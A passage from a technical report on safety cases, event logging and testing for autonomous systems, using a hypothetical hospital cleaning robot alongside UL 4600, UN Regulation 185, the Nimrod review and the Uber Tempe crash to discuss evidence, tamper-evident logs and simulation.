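Every entry is genuine, and the test engineer signed the result. But version 2.1 limited the robot to 0.6 m/s on wet floors, and the maker raised the limit in version 2.3 after hospitals complained about slow cleaning. Nobody repeated the test, so the maker has no evidence that the robot it is selling meets R-12.

The test clearance of 0.44 m suggests that the robot was moving more slowly than the version on sale, which travels at 0.75 m/s. By the stopping formula, a robot moving at that speed on a wet floor should stop about 0.21 m from the person, while one moving at 0.6 m/s should stop about 0.46 m away. An auditor would miss this discrepancy if they checked only that R-12 had a passing test. Comparing the result with the calculation would lead them to ask how fast the robot had been going.

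Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases to catch such breaks. The argument is linked to the current engineering records, and software identifies which claims a change affects. In this example, if D-31 changed, the software would flag R-12 and its test for review. The method works only if someone has recorded the link between the speed limit and the requirement, and Wagner and Carlan concede that building the automatic analysis is difficult and takes time.

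### How UL 4600 judges a safety case

UL 4600 sets criteria for judging whether an autonomous product's safety case is complete and well formed. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." Work on the standard began after a prototype Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and UL published the first edition in April 2020.

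The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this edition as adding driverless trucks. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's meeting notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), records that the committee met in April 2026 to consider proposals that included an annex with an example safety case. Because changes are under discussion, a contract should specify which edition applies.

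Each clause of the standard contains a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics the author of the safety case has to consider. Koopman calls them a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. The prompts have four grades, which differ in how freely the author may depart from them:

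| Grade | When the author may deviate |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never |
| Required | Only if the prompt is inherently incompatible with the product, with the reason on record |
| Highly recommended | If the author records a good reason |
| Recommended | Freely |

An author who leaves a situation out of the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work) must argue that the exclusion is acceptably safe, as UL (2023) explains in the standard's scope. In one of the standard's examples, the maker of a vehicle not designed for snow must still argue that the vehicle can stop safely if unexpected snow falls during a journey, and show that this will happen rarely enough for an occasional stop in a traffic lane to be acceptable. The cleaning robot's maker could similarly exclude ramps, but would have to explain what keeps the robot off them and what happens if it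 reaches one anyway.

One of the few specific documents UL 4600 prescribes is a hazard log, a running list of the hazards the maker has found and what it has done about them. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), which describes the first edition, any reasonable method of finding the hazards can be acceptable, and no design process is compulsory. An auditor can learn a lot from the dates in the log. If the maker entered every hazard in the week before an assessment, the log probably played no part in the design.

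The standard also covers the risk of the whole product. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that one of the standard's highly recommended prompts is to add up the risks from all the hazards. Suppose the robot fleet had 20 hazards that each caused a serious injury once in 50 years (invented figures). Each might look tolerable alone, but together they would cause a serious injury every two and a half years on average.

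UL states that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk, and contains no requirements for ethical decisions about releasing a product. This is sensible enough, since nobody had settled on a technology for driverless cars in 2020, and a committee of engineers should not decide how much risk the public bears. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* observes that under UL 4600 the author of the safety case must make that decision, because the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case".

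Two makers of identical cleaning robots could both conform to UL 4600 while one accepted ten times as many injuries as the other. A hospital should check the safety case for the level of risk the maker accepted before reading its conclusion. It may have to insist on seeing the case, because the standard does not require makers to show it to outsiders. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that the assessment report covers how far the maker conformed but not the contents of the case.

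The cleaning robot's maker would need other standards besides UL 4600, which covers vehicles that work without human supervision. Its scope names surface cleaning as an intended function whose details belong in a product standard, such as IEC 63327. UL 4600 also doesn't cover whether a nurse can competently take control of the robot. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

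### The safety case in UN Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185 will make the safety case a condition of approval for driverless vehicles. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object (United Nations, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the parallel draft global technical regulation.

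The manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that its automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Much of the detail concerns how well the tests cover the situations the vehicle will meet. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this coverage, quotes the main provisions. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that they cover the operational design domain and its boundaries. The assessor then checks whether simulations, track tests and road tests together support the claims. Strong results from one kind of test can make up for gaps in another, but the manufacturer has to show that they do.

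Like UL 4600, these provisions let the manufacturer set its own targets. Under UL 4600, however, the independent assessor may be the manufacturer's own employee, whereas under the Regulation a public authority reads the safety case and can refuse approval. The authority therefore judges what counts as "reasonable", although the term still has no numerical definition.

Authorities in different countries could interpret the word differently, and each must generally accept the others' approvals, so a manufacturer might be tempted to apply to the most lenient one. The UN's guidance is meant to prevent this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the version of 13 November 2026 is intended to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules, and it includes advice on structuring a safety case. The guidance introduces no new obligations,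 according to the site's summary of the spring draft.

Proposals made during the drafting suggest what the guidance may advise. One from the European Commission would have assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, since none of these is enough alone. Another would have manufacturers test with a realistic range of users instead of relying on their own engineers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption, so the Regulation could be in force for some weeks before its parties formally agree how to interpret it.

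The United States may also issue advice on safety cases, since NHTSA has listed them as a possible chapter of its planned guidance.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the York methods

UL 4600 and the UN rules describe what a finished safety case must cover, but engineers also need advice on producing the evidence. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, mainly those that drive themselves in limited conditions. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the specification as a complement to UL 4600 and argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for such systems. A manufacturer could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the work and UL 4600 to check the resulting argument for gaps.

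For machine learning, the best-known method is AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. According to Wagner and Carlan, its GSN patterns are used to argue that a machine-learning component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. In six stages, engineers define the component's role in the system, write its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and check it again after building it into the system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

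For the robot's person detector, the engineers would first establish that missing a person could lead to a collision. In the second stage, they would turn "trigger a stop by 1.0 m" into requirements the model can meet, such as how often it may miss a person at that distance and in which lighting. In the data stage, they would justify the training images as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and would have to explain why if only three of 50,000 images showed someone on the floor.

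AMLAS assumes that the developer already knows what the component must do. York's companion method, SACE (2022), covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Its eight stages run from the operating context and hazardous scenarios, through a concept for safe operation, requirements, design and hazardous failures, to verification. One stage covers what the system does when it leaves its intended context, such as when a cleaning robot rolls through an open door into a car park. The methods complement each other, because a robot can be unsafe even if its detector meets all its requirements, and a sound plan for the robot is useless if the detector can't detect people. Neither method specifies how often the detector may acceptably miss a person.

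### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main criticism of safety cases is that the company writing one knows the conclusion before it starts. It writes the case to sell a product, so it has much more reason to look for evidence that the product is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005. It left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and wrongly assessed the hazard that probably caused the fire. The review blamed a general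 assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

The safety case gave false comfort, and the review faulted the way people had prepared it. The review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who knew the aircraft do more of the work. A robot maker could make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because the previous one never hurt anyone, when the previous one had worked only at night in empty corridors.

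Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that trying to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. She recommends that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, while they can still change the design. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other ways of regulating safety.

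Her point about bias is persuasive, but a maker can do the hazard analysis she wants and include the results in a safety case. UL 4600's prompts encourage this by drawing authors' attention to unpleasant possibilities. They are less useful if an author answers each with the shortest sentence that will pass, which is roughly how the Nimrod's safety case became what Haddon-Cave called a "tick-box" exercise. Her point about evidence is harder to answer. Safety cases have spread through several industries, but few researchers have compared systems that had them with similar systems that didn't, and such comparisons are difficult because serious accidents are rare.

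William Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in three real safety cases, two from air traffic management and one for a nuclear waste repository. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), lists fallacies such as circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. Three cases are too few to show how common these errors are, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But professionals wrote these safety cases for dangerous systems, so a start-up writing its first one is unlikely to do better without help.

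Wagner and Carlan's framework tries to rule out two kinds of excuse. The first is that developers can set low targets before release because later updates will fix the bugs. The second is that they can neglect well-established practices, such as functional safety, because nobody yet agrees on the best way to make machine learning safe. An auditor can search a safety case for both.

### Recorded doubts, independent challenge and confidence

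Defenders of safety cases have tried to include objections in the argument. One method is to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The white gown in the robot's argument is an example. In eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, engineers gain confidence in a claim by eliminating doubts about it. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added symbols for challenges, so a diagram can show a doubt next to the claim it concerns.

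This makes a diagram without doubts look suspicious, but an author can still list only doubts that are easy to dismiss. The robot's maker might record and eliminate ten doubts about the brakes and never mention the white gown. Wagner and Carlan have published the first nine levels of their argument template and invite outsiders to send them defeaters, which brings in people with no stake in the answer. The driverless-truck company Aurora has published the first four levels of its own argument. Outsiders can criticise the reasoning in the published levels, but they would need the supporting evidence to know whether the claims are true.

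A maker can also pay an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the safety case, but independence alone doesn't ensure a thorough review. The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, for the Nimrod, and according to the Nimrod review, QinetiQ endorsed the work without having read BAE's reports. A reviewer also needs time, access to the records, and instructions to find the weakest claim. An auditor can check the review by asking what changed because of it. If a reviewer spent three weeks on the robot's safety case and raised no doubt that altered a claim, a test or the design, either the case was unusually good or the review was inadequate.

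Other researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be. Some use Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities for many connected statements, and others use methods that represent ignorance separately from disbelief. A deliberately crude version shows both the attraction and the difficulty. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the robot's three sub-claims, treats them as independent and needs all three to be true, confidence in the top claim is:

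0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

The calculation usefully shows that small doubts add up. But if the maker split the same argument into six sub-claims and the assessor again gave each 95%, the result would drop to about 74% for the same robot and the same evidence. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, which is doubtful because dirty water could make the claims about detection and faults fail together. It also leaves out anything the author forgot to include.

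More sophisticated methods avoid some of these problems but still depend on numbers that people estimate. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results. They found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice, and recommended further validation before anyone used such figures to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

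The hospital would learn more about the cleaning robot from a list of open doubts, including who accepted each one and why, than from a single percentage. If the doubt about the white gown is still on that list when the robot goes on sale, the hospital can demand a laser scanner, keep the robot off certain wards, or change the gowns.

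## Recording what the system did

A safety case sets out in advance the reasons to expect that a robot will stop for people. If the robot later hits a patient in a corridor, an investigator needs to know what happened, and there may be no one who saw it. The robot's log is often the best evidence, but only if its designers decided beforehand what to record and how often.

### What a log must contain

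Suppose the cleaning robot hits a patient in a white gown who is standing by a white wall. An outsider would need these entries to reconstruct the collision:

| Entry | Illustrative record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.2 | The order of events, and the matching moment on the corridor's security camera |
| Inputs | Scanner distance 0.9 m; camera frame 48,210 | Whether the sensors picked up the patient |
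| Internal decision | Object classified as wall; path clear | Whether the software missed the patient or misjudged what it had detected |
| Command | Continue at 1.0 m/s | Whether the software tried to brake |
| Actuator response | Wheel speed 1.0 m/s; brakes open | Whether the brakes carried out the command |
| Software version | 2.3 | Which design documents and test results apply |
| Human intervention | Nurse pressed the emergency stop at 14:03:08.1 | Whether the robot stopped by itself |

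Some entries that look redundant in normal operation are needed when something fails. If the log recorded commands but not actuator responses, a robot with broken brakes would appear to have stopped as commanded. If it left out the nurse's button press, the maker might count the event as a successful automatic stop.

The robot's components also need to record events against a common clock. The computer that processes the camera images and the controller that works the brakes may have separate clocks. If the brake controller's clock were 0.2 s behind the computer's, a reaction that took 0.3 s would appear to an auditor to take 0.1 s.

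The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, offers a model for recording the software version. It defines an identification number that the manufacturer assigns to the software relevant to the approval. If a robot's log included a similar number, an auditor could see, for example, that the robot hit a patient while running version 2.3, although the maker had tested only version 2.1.

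### Crash recorders, control recorders and decision logs

Many cars have an event data recorder, or crash recorder. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data in temporary memory and saves them only when an event triggers it. UN Regulation No. 160 sets requirements for these recorders in cars. The 2021 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not cover the vehicle's identity and location, information about the driver, or the date and time of the event. This protects drivers' privacy, but an investigator must use other evidence to show that the data come from the crash in question.

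Crash recorders can also fail to save anything when a car hits a pedestrian. Under Regulation No. 160, the main triggers are a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 s and the firing of a safety device such as an airbag. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h loses about 2 km/h, so the collision may not trigger the recorder unless the car has a device that fires to protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet.

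In March 2026, UN experts chose a rate of ten samples a second, rather than two, for the next version of crash recorders, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators wanted the higher rate to help reconstruct accidents, while industry objected to the burden. A November 2026 proposal would have a new group write requirements for automated vehicles and consider more sensitive triggers and data that survive a fire.

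A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) was originally meant only to show whether a person or the automation was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that it must also keep data for a defined period and prevent tampering. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires such a recorder to log each handover between driver and system, with a time accurate to within one second. This is accurate enough to show who was driving for most of a journey, but it may not show who was driving in the last second before a crash.

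A continuous decision log records much more. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed one in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. It would record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. They call the box ethical because they consider it essential for establishing who is accountable for an accident, and they doubt that the public will trust robots without it. Winfield and colleagues add that investigators ideally need details of the robot's internal decisions before the accident. The IEEE 7001 draft requires these details from level 3 upwards.

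### The Uber crash in Tempe

An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much a decision log can add. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact and published its report in November 2019.

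| Time before impact | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, a laser scanner, detected her; the system classified her as "other" and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 s | The system classified her as a vehicle, again stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
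| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, again stationary |
| 1.5 s | The system classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any emergency action |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended; the system began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel, which switched off the automation |

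The car had been travelling at about 71 km/h and hit her at about 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

A crash recorder alone would have shown that the car hardly slowed before it hit a woman, but it would have shown the same if the car's sensors had been broken. The decision data showed that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, and a car braking hard could have stopped in about three. A control recorder accurate only to a second could not have shown whether the operator took over before or after the impact.

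Investigators needed information about the software's design, as well as the log, to understand why the changing labels mattered. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross the road outside a crosswalk. It had deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms.

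The car's computers also couldn't show why the operator reacted so late. A camera facing her showed that she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and records from a streaming service helped investigators establish that she had been using her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Without both the driving data and the video, investigators might have blamed only the software or only the operator.

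### How much the robot should record

The cleaning robot's maker can afford a detailed log. Suppose the robot writes ten records a second, each of 200 bytes, during a 16-hour working day. These figures are illustrative:

10 × 200 bytes × 57,600 seconds = 115,200,000 bytes, or 115.2 MB a day

A 64 GB memory card would hold about a year and a half of such days. A 200-byte record has room for the time, distances, decision, command and brake response, but not for a picture. Video at only 2 million bits a second would add 14.4 GB a day, 125 times as much as the records. The maker could therefore log the numbers continuously and keep video only around a trigger such as a sudden stop.

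Recording once a second would reduce the log to 11.5 MB a day, but it would save very little money and lose most of the detail of each stop, which takes only 1.3 s.

Imagine two robots approaching a person. One triggers its stop at 1.0 m, as the specification requires, and its brakes act 0.3 s later. The other triggers at 0.9 m, which is too late, but has brakes that act after 0.2 s. Both start slowing down at 0.7 m and come to rest 0.2 m away. With one record a second, their logs could be identical:

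| Time after the robot reaches 1.0 m | Distance to the person | Speed | Stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 s | 1.4 m | 1.0 m/s | No |
| 0.6 s | about 0.45 m | 0.7 m/s | Yes |
| 1.6 s | 0.2 m | 0 | Yes |

An auditor could not tell from these records which robot had broken the requirement. At ten records a second, one would fall in the 0.1 s between the correct trigger and the late one, and it would show the faulty robot less than 1.0 m from the person with no stop command.

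Brief faults are also easy to miss. If the detector lost a person for 0.3 s, a log with one record a second would have only a 30% chance of showing it. Such a lapse might do no harm when the person is five metres away, but the maker would want to know about it before it happened at one metre. The robot could write an extra record, with a precise timestamp, whenever the detector changes its classification or the software triggers a stop.

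### What the laws require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, a similar duty.

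The Act lists what to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify how often to record or whether to include internal decisions.

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to supply more detail. ISO says it covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, as well as an information model, and that developers are to use it alongside a risk management system. In autumn 2025, Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft had reached consensus and would go to a ballot within weeks. Following the standard does not yet give a presumption of conformity with Article 12.

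The Machinery Regulation, which covers the cleaning robot, sets more specific periods for keeping logs. After sale, a machine must be able to log interventions and each new version of its safety software, and keep the log available for five years after the upload. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, it must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and keep those data available for one year after collection. Both logs are only for showing an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the Regulation.

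UN Regulation No. 185 makes the DSSAD more like a flight recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the system must record when automated driving starts and stops, when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and when the system falls back to a safer state. Around a trigger such as a collision, it must also record the vehicle's motion and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the working groups made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. In Tempe, this would have covered the whole period from the first radar detection to the collision.

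| Law | Required records | Interval or minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Machinery Regulation, safety software | Interventions and software versions uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems | Data on safety-related decisions | One year after collection |
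| UN Regulation No. 185 | Times of changes in control and departures from the design domain; motion, sensor data and images around a trigger | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after the trigger |

The one-year rule might not apply to the cleaning robot if its person detector doesn't count as "self-evolving", but the maker should probably keep the decision data for a year anyway. Storing a year of the illustrative log, about 42 GB, costs much less than arguing about the definition after an accident.

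Even a year may be too short a time to keep logs. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A maker could lawfully delete a log and then need it for its defence. The maker should therefore copy the relevant part of the log as soon as anyone reports a collision, and keep the copy until no claim is possible.

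Recorders that depend on a trigger also fail to record most near misses. If the robot stops a few centimetres from a patient, there is no collision to trigger the recorder. The UN experts who discussed near misses in March 2026 found that they first had to clarify what a near miss is and what recording such events would contribute to safety. A hospital robot's maker has an easier task, because it can define a near miss as any stop less than 0.2 m from a person.

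### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if the maker could have edited it after the collision. A hash chain makes such editing detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different value. The robot calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

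hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting hash. If someone changed "continue" to "brake" in record 5,000, that record would no longer match its hash. If they recalculated that hash, the hash of record 5,001 would no longer match, so they would have to recalculate every hash to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the robot can sign the latest hash once a minute with a secret key stored in a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. A maker that kept a copy of the secret key could still rewrite the log and sign it again. The robot should therefore also send each signed hash to the hospital, a total of less than 100 kB a day. If the maker then rewrote the log, its hashes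 would no longer match the hospital's copies.

These methods show that a record hasn't changed since the robot signed it, but not that the record was true. If a dirty scanner measured 3.0 m when the patient was 0.9 m away, the robot would sign the wrong distance, and the signature would still be valid.

They also can't show that a record is missing if the software never wrote it. Suppose the software discarded every record in which the detector gave an uncertain result about whether a person was present. The remaining records would form an unbroken chain, and the robot would look more reliable than it was. Numbering the records helps only if the software assigns the numbers before it discards anything. An auditor can also check that there is a record for every tenth of a second, but software written to deceive could fill the gaps with invented records.

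The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the robot. The auditor can use a separate camera to film several stops, including some that ought to confuse the detector, and compare the film with the log. This would expose a faulty clock or scanner as well as missing entries. It wouldn't prove that the log was accurate on the day of the collision, although footage from the hospital's security camera might.

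### Logging end-to-end systems

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash partly because Uber's software divided driving into steps, and they could read the results of each one. The software classified each object, predicted its path and then planned the car's movement. In some newer "end-to-end" systems, a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. That model might never produce a label like "bicycle" for the log to record.

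Japan raised this problem with the UN's working group on automated driving on 2 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said in its submission that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, because they depend less on high-definition maps. But it also raised concerns about how opaque their decision-making is, whether anyone can reproduce their behaviour, and how investigators would find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules.

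A later update from Japan summarised responses from governments and industry. GlobalAutoRegs reports that respondents generally considered UN Regulation No. 185 applicable to end-to-end systems and did not want these systems treated as a special case. They also agreed that explainability and root-cause analysis are important. Japan now wants to study explainability further and discuss possible changes to the Regulation or its guidance.

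It is reasonable to argue against separate rules for one kind of software, because such rules can go out of date quickly and approval already depends mainly on how the whole vehicle behaves. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) finds that the EU's existing rules for driverless vehicles use scenarios to test overall behaviour rather than the mechanisms of particular components. Eriksson concludes that under these rules the uncertainties are never resolved during approval, and that both the technology and the regulation are instead adjusted continually once the vehicles are on the road. If so, good records matter even more, because engineers can't correct a fault reliably until they know its cause.

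Investigators can still learn a lot about an end-to-end system if they can replay its decision. They would need the exact sensor data and model version, and whatever the model had stored from previous moments. They could then change one thing at a time, such as by removing a bicycle from the images, and see whether the car brakes. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded data through a revised version of its software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

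A replay may not match the original run exactly, because compressed images can differ slightly from those the model received, and some computers produce slightly different results each time they run the same model. An exact replay shows which changes would have altered the decision but may not show why.

The UN could require manufacturers to record enough for an independent investigator to reproduce a safety-critical decision, whatever the system's design. The cleaning robot's maker could meet a similar requirement for its person detector by keeping every version of the detector and the original camera images from around each trigger. If the robot hit the patient in the white gown, investigators could change the gown's colour in the images and run the detector again to test whether the colour affected the result.

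### Privacy and access

EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data, such as images of patients, for longer than necessary, and the AI Act lets that law override its six-month minimum. Saving images only around triggers reduces the problem. With ten triggers a day and the UN's interval of 14 seconds, the robot would keep 140 seconds of video instead of 16 hours. If the log contained only a hash of each image, the hospital could later delete the images without breaking the chain.

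Someone must also decide who may read the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which DSSAD data must be easy to retrieve through an interface that follows a public standard. The guidance would have the vehicle display when someone had activated or deactivated automated driving, but restrict access to the exact times to comply with data protection rules. An open interface is important because investigators cannot read data in a secret format without the maker's help.

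The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers, objected in February to parts of the draft Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also requires a DSSAD. The group complained that the draft would give "authorized entities" access without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow. It also warned that showing location data on the dashboard screen could expose people's movements. These are fair criticisms. A driver's former partner, for example, might use the screen to find out where the driver has been.

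The group also worried that the recorded data, the safety case and internal safety records could be used against manufacturers in court, and it asked that internal safety analyses be protected from use as admissions. This would make it harder for injured people to prove their claims, but it may be worth considering because engineers may write less candidly if they expect lawyers to read their doubts. US law already makes a similar distinction for accident investigations. Courts hearing claims for damages may not admit the NTSB's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its factual reports. The law could likewise give some protection to engineers' speculation without letting manufacturers withhold the log of what the car did.

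The Machinery Regulation lets an authority demand the cleaning robot's safety records but gives the hospital and the patient no such right. The hospital should therefore make sure the purchase contract entitles it to a copy of the robot's log after any collision, along with the software needed to read it.

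## Testing whether the safety protocol works

A log shows how the cleaning robot has behaved, but before selling it, the maker also needs evidence of how it will behave around people it hasn't encountered. The European Commission's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles distinguish three kinds of test scenario. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable everyday situations, critical scenarios include unlikely conditions such as low sun dazzling a camera, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. For the robot, these might be a porter walking past, a patient in a white gown against a white wall, and a failed scanner. No single test method covers all three well, so makers combine several.

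### Review and formal verification

The cheapest method is for someone other than the author to read the design and the code. A reviewer might notice that nobody wrote a requirement for people lying on the floor, which tests of the existing requirements would never reveal. But reviewers get tired and tend to see what they expect, so a signed review with no comments on 10,000 lines of code is weak evidence that the protocol works. To repeat a review, an auditor needs the version of the code that the reviewer read, the questions the reviewer raised and the answers.

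Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a stated property in every situation the mathematics describes. For the robot, the property might be that whenever the scanner measures an object within 1.0 m, the software commands the brakes within 0.1 s. Engineers write a precise model of the software, and a program called a model checker explores every state the model can reach. It might find that if a nurse presses "resume" at the instant the scanner detects someone, the "resume" message cancels the scanner's message. Testers could run the robot for months without the two events coinciding.

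A proof applies to the real system only if its model and assumptions match that system. The scanner's stop is much easier to verify than the camera's neural network, because engineers can define "an object within 1.0 m" mathematically but nobody can define "a person" that way. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs, which they traced to false assumptions, mostly about how the verified code connected to the rest of the system. An auditor who has the model, the property, the assumptions and the right version of the tool can rerun a proof exactly, but checking that the model still matches the software on sale is harder.

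### Simulation

A simulation lets a maker run thousands of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. Outsiders can also learn a lot about a system this way. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, as a black box in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They generated dozens of test cases for each of 14 driving skills, ran each case three times because the system's behaviour varied, and counted a single collision as failure.

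The system passed 6 of the 14. It never hit anyone at a crosswalk, but 79% of the tests in which people crossed elsewhere ended in a collision. Testing only at crosswalks would have shown no collisions with pedestrians.

Liu and colleagues then had the system drive through simulated traffic in which other vehicles made dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do. They corrected for this with importance sampling. If the simulation makes a dangerous move 1,000 times more common than it really is, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. They estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulated traffic also exposed failures that nobody had thought to test for, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed.

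These results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human drivers with five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles and the real ones 3.00, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically. But the cleaning robot's maker would most need to know whether a simulated camera misses the same people as a real one, and this comparison doesn't show that.

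The new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to justify their test methods as well as their results. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a "testing credibility framework" that covers simulation, track tests and road tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain, the linked programs that make up a simulation. The EU's 2022 rules set five criteria for a toolchain: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces reality, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the necessary training, and whether it suits its purpose.

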